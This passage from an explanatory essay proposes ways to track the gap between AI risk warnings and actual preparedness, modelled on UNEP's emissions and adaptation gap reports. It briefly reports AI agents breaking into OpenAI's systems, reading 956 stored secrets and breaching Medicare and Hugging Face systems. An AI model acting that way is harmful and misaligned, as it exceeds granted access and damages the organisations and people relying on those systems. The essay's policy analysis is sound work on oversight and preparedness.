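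Mengesha's argument that companies leave the cost to others doesn't fully explain why OpenAI didn't act on its alert in June. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, so the company would have gained a great deal by acting. A more ordinary explanation is that staff misjudged the warning. The paper is also conceptual and doesn't measure how much anyone spends on either kind of work.

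Other fields have dealt with the coordination problem by deciding in advance who must tell whom. International health rules set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents, so nobody has to agree on terms during a crisis. Mengesha proposes similar advance planning for AI, through a registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of imagined emergencies. Each organisation would specify what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

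Mengesha accepts that organisations might file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. The registry would then have the same weakness as the Global Health Security Index, because it would only collect documents about preparedness. Mengesha's minimum version therefore includes regular exercises in which the people who wrote the plans have to use them together. An exercise simulating a breach like the Medicare one could have shown, before any real agent got in, that an urgent message might sit unread in a public mailbox for a day and a half.

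## How the gap could be tracked over time

An exercise shows how well an organisation can respond on one day. Measuring the same things in the same way every year would show whether preparations are catching up with the warnings. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) already does this for climate change. Its Emissions Gap Report, now in its seventeenth edition, compares the world's emissions with a climate target. Its Adaptation Gap Report compares the money that developing countries need for protection against climate change with the money they get.

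### How the UN measures the climate gaps

The Emissions Gap Report starts from a target that governments set themselves in the 2015 Paris Agreement, when they promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, describe the gap as the difference between where emissions are heading under countries' policies and pledges and where they need to be. The table shows the main figures from the 2026 edition, taken from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

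| If countries... | Emissions in 2035, compared with 2025 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| continue their current policies | – | 2.8°C |
| keep their latest pledges | 11–15% lower | 2.6°C |
| also reach their net-zero targets | – | 2.1°C |
| follow the target pathway | 45% lower | 1.5°C or less (about a 50% chance) |

If countries kept all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above the target pathway. That figure is from UNEP's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). For comparison, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion.

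A year earlier, the gap was 23 billion tonnes, according to Mail & Guardian. The reported gap has since fallen by nearly a third because UNEP changed the pathway it uses as a benchmark. In the old pathway, emissions started falling in 2020, which didn't happen. The new one starts in 2025, allows higher emissions in 2035, and lets warming reach 1.7–1.8°C before it comes back down. Measured against the old pathway, the gap would have grown to 25 billion tonnes. UNEP publishes both numbers, so readers can see the effect of the change.

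UNEP also compares pledges with the target, to show whether the pledges are too weak, and policies with pledges, to show whether countries are keeping them. In 2026 the gap between policies and pledges shrank mainly because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP no longer counted its pledge, which made countries as a whole look better at keeping their pledges.

Changes in method and data can affect the results as much as changes in policy. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that a new method explained a third of the 0.3°C fall in projected warming in UNEP's 2025 report. Projected warming then rose in 2026, partly because UNEP revised past emissions upwards, according to a report author in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

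The Adaptation Gap Report is a closer model for AI. A sea wall, a drought-resistant crop and a flood warning system have no common unit of protection, so UNEP compares the money needed with the money provided. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, but in 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public funding, about a tenth of the need, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* reports that developing countries also spend $50 billion a year themselves. Including that money would raise the share to roughly a quarter.

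Measuring a gap doesn't close it. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But they are still near their record level, and the world can no longer stay below 1.5°C of warming. Nobody knows how much worse things would be without the annual reports.

### What carries over to AI

Like UNEP, an AI tracker could separate existing measures from promised ones, give ranges of uncertainty and revise its figures openly. But it would have no target to measure against, because governments have never agreed on an acceptable level of AI risk. It would also lack a common unit like the one climate scientists use when they convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming. Nobody knows how to convert tests for hacking ability and stockpiles of vaccines into the same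 unit. Physics also connects emissions to temperature, whereas the effect of safety spending on the risk of catastrophe is mostly guesswork.

Without an agreed target, a tracker can use what particular people have asked for. The table does this for four requests.

| Request | Level requested | In place | If promises are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the American safety institute (Obernolte) | $100 million a year | $10 million | $20 million, if Congress passes the bill and provides the money |
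| Safety frameworks from the companies that signed at Seoul | 20 companies | 12 at the end of 2025 | 20 |
| Outside evaluators with an employee's access (Amodei) | Every frontier developer | Anthropic, in part | Anthropic |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues) | 33% | About 6% of research compute at Anthropic in one week of July 2026 | Unknown |

The American institute is $90 million short and would still be $80 million short if the bill passed, so most of its gap exists because nobody has promised enough. The Seoul gap consists entirely of unkept promises. The American gap calls for a bigger commitment, and the Seoul gap calls for pressure on eight named companies.

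These rows show whether people did what somebody asked, which may not be enough to make anyone safe. Because the rows are not averaged into one score, a reader who thinks the one-third figure is arbitrary can ignore that row and still use the others.

UNEP's estimate of climate adaptation needs draws partly on countries' own plans, many of which include costs. Few governments, if any, have published a plan with costs for dealing with an AI emergency. Asking them to write one would be an easy first step. A tracker could then measure governments against the level of preparedness their own plans call for, which they would find hard to dismiss.

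### Deciding what protection to look for

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how well a whole country could withstand harm from AI. They sort indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers the conditions that make a country easy to hurt, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
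- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Vulnerability is useful in a gap measure because it affects how much protection a country needs. If two countries have equally good cyber defences but only one has moved its hospitals and water supply online, that country has the larger gap.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia but decided not to score the country, because without a definition of an ideal level of resilience they couldn't judge whether Australia's was adequate. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show whether Australia is ahead of other countries but not whether it is safe. They also left out loss of control over AI, one of the main dangers in the warnings, because nobody had defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. They still found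 specific weaknesses, for example in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies, since indicators like population health make little sense for them.

One way to decide what level is adequate is to work backwards from possible emergencies, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does. It collects scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, it varies three features, such as whether someone intends the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible rather than to pick the most likely ones. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations then failed to anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

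The assessment starts with the abilities a government would need in each scenario, such as being able to shut down a deployed model. Raters first judge, yes or no, whether the scenario calls for each ability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate how effective the ability would be and how much using it would harm others, each on a three-point scale.

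A small team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, with at most two ratings for each, so the results are illustrative. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If that is right, a government could go from having 6 of those 12 abilities to having 11 and still fail in an emergency, even though a tracker would show strong progress.

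Mengesha and colleagues list what governments need but don't check what any government has. Gandhi and colleagues can collect data on what a country has but lack a standard to compare it with. A tracker could use Mengesha and colleagues' framework to set required levels and Gandhi and colleagues' framework to organise the data on whether countries meet them.

### A procedure to repeat each year

1. List the warnings and what they ask for. Each entry should give the date, the exact words and the people addressed. Warnings that request nothing, like the 2023 statement on extinction, belong on the list too, with that fact noted. The compilers should decide in advance which warnings qualify, and make sure that the list covers different dangers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios once concerned terrorism, which biased the resulting list of abilities.
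2. Write down the level each request requires before collecting any data. If a request is too vague for a number, the tracker should give a range or leave it unscored. Economic models can supply another level for spending, though the range will be wide.
3. Choose two or three indicators of each type. Inputs could include institute budgets and developers' own disclosures of compute. Outputs could include legal duties in force and outside tests that finish before a model's release. Outcomes could include the time from a breach to its discovery, and results from unannounced exercises. With 50 indicators, somebody could always find a few that had improved.
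4. Freeze the definitions, including the narrow and wide ones of safety work, for a set period, perhaps three years.
5. Record the source, date, period and uncertainty of every number, and whether it comes from an organisation with an interest in it. "None" and "not found" need separate codes.
6. Publish the results and all later corrections. When a definition changes, the compilers should recalculate earlier years, or at least show one year under both definitions as UNEP did with its two pathways.

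Definitions can also stay fixed for too long. The American scenarios still shaped the list of abilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to revisit their lists whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance. For AI, a signpost might be the first breach that shuts down a hospital, or the first model that can do a month of a hacker's work.

### An example with invented numbers

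Suppose a country spends $100 million on AI in its first year, including $2 million on safety. Three years later it spends $300 million, including $12 million on safety. Safety's share has doubled from 2% to 4%, while other AI spending has grown from $98 million to $288 million.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 4 | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other spending per dollar of safety | $49 | $24 | Narrows |
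| Other spending minus safety spending | $96 million | $276 million | Widens |
| Shortfall from a fixed need of $10 million | $8 million | None | Closes |
| Shortfall from a need that rises from $10 million to $40 million | $8 million | $28 million | Widens |
| Shortfall from a third of all AI spending | $31 million | $88 million | Widens |

If a minister announced that safety's share had doubled and an opponent replied that the difference had nearly tripled, both would be right. The last row alone could support a similar argument, because the shortfall grew from $31 million to $88 million but fell from 94% to 88% of the required amount.

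The plain difference is the worst of these measures because it treats equal spending as the goal. It can also widen for a long time while safety spending catches up. If each kind of spending kept growing at its current rate, the difference would increase for about another 11 years, and safety spending would overtake the other kind about two years after that. The ratio shows priorities better, but it doesn't show whether the safety work is sufficient.

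Whether the gap has closed can be judged only against the required level, which is also the most disputed number. In this example, a fixed need would make sense if the $10 million paid for a safeguard that works equally well for any model, and a rising need would make sense if every new model required longer and more expensive tests. A tracker should publish the spending, the ratio and the shortfall under at least two stated assumptions about the need, so that readers can debate those assumptions directly.

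### Comparing preparation with the growth of capabilities

UNEP can compare the speed of progress with the speed required because it measures both in tonnes. Countries would have to cut emissions by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035 to reach the target pathway, about four times the 1.2–1.6% a year that their pledges imply.

The same calculation would be misleading for AI. The two outside counts found about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, a growth rate of 26% a year. METR estimated that in late 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, an increase of 100%. Dividing 100% by 26% doesn't show that AI capabilities are growing four times as fast as the safety field, because the 100% is the increase in one company's pace of improvement, while the 26% is growth in the number of researchers.

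That would be meaningless, partly because the figures cover different years and one of them concerns a single company, but also because the 26% is growth in a number of people and the 100% is growth in a speed. If Anthropic had improved its models at a constant speed all year, the second figure would have been zero, even though the models got better.

Measuring capability directly, as the British institute does with its time horizons for hacking, wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody knows how many more safety researchers the world needs when models can complete hacking tasks twice as long. It may need no more if the models still can't finish any serious attack, or many more if they have just become able to.

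Some comparisons use the same unit. An institute's testing budget and the cost of testing one model thoroughly are both in dollars, so a tracker could report how many models the institute can afford to test each year. A hypothetical budget of $5 million would cover five models at $1 million each, but only two if better models take longer to test and the cost rises to $2.5 million. A tracker could also compare the time an intruder needs to do damage with the time a developer takes to notice. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents took a weekend, and OpenAI took nine or ten days to notice.

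### How the measure could go wrong

Once people's reputations or funding depend on an indicator, they will look for the easiest way to improve it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If a tracker counts outside tests, a developer can order ten short ones instead of two thorough ones. The compilers can make this harder by pairing indicators, such as the number of tests and the number of releases that tests delayed or changed. They should also keep withdrawn promises on the list, marked as such, so that no company can improve its record by withdrawing a promise, as the American withdrawal improved the world's record.

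An easier way to inflate preparedness figures is to relabel existing work. According to Down To Earth, the Adaptation Gap Report looked at 111 investments by 13 funds that pay for climate adaptation. Only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale, 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus. Some of the 75 may still do a lot of good, and the labels aren't necessarily all dishonest, but counting all 111 equally would greatly overstate the effort. Anyone tracking the gap for AI could sort safety budgets into the same three groups and have an outsider check a random sample of projects.

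Composite scores have a different flaw. A good result in one area can hide a disastrous one in another. If country A scores 90 for its rules but only 10 for its emergency response, and country B scores 50 for both, they tie at 50 when the two areas have equal weight. A leads by 58 to 50 if rules count for 60% of the total, and trails by 42 to 50 if emergency response does.

Weighting remains a problem even without explicit weights. Mengesha and colleagues count every scenario equally, and they acknowledge that their choice of scenarios then becomes the weighting. Ten scenarios about cyberattacks and two about biological weapons would make cyber defence look five times as important as biodefence. They judge each ability by whether it meets several conditions at once, instead of adding up points, and they show the results under different decision rules. In their pilot, mobilising institutions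 came out near the top under most rules. But when they counted only abilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

Missing data from the early years is the hardest problem to fix later. Developers published little about their safety compute before 2026, so nobody can draw a reliable trend from 2023. Climate researchers have a similar difficulty. Mail & Guardian notes that underreporting makes it hard to establish the full damage from disasters. A tracker can limit the harm by comparing only companies with data for both years, and by asking developers to preserve their old records even if they won't publish them yet. It should leave missing years blank, because entering a zero would make the next year look like a sharp improvement.

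### One index or several numbers?

A single index would have advantages. Ministers and journalists can remember one number, and companies dislike falling in a ranking. A table of 12 indicators with footnotes may be more accurate, but fewer people will read it, and those who do can cite only the indicator that suits them.

The climate reports are nevertheless a poor argument for an AI index. UNEP can give one figure for the emissions gap because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Even so, it publishes one gap for 1.5°C and another for 2°C, and it reports on adaptation separately instead of averaging it with emissions. AI preparedness is more like adaptation. It is also harder to summarize, because one missing piece can make the others useless and an average would hide that.

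A short table is a better choice than an index. Each row would cover one request and show the level requested, the level in place and the level that would exist if people kept their promises. The headline figure could be the number of requests fully met. As far as the public evidence shows, none of the four in the table above had been fully met by December 2026. This count is also crude, because it weights each request equally and ignores partial progress. But a reader can check four rows in a minute, whereas checking an index means first working out how its compilers chose the weights.
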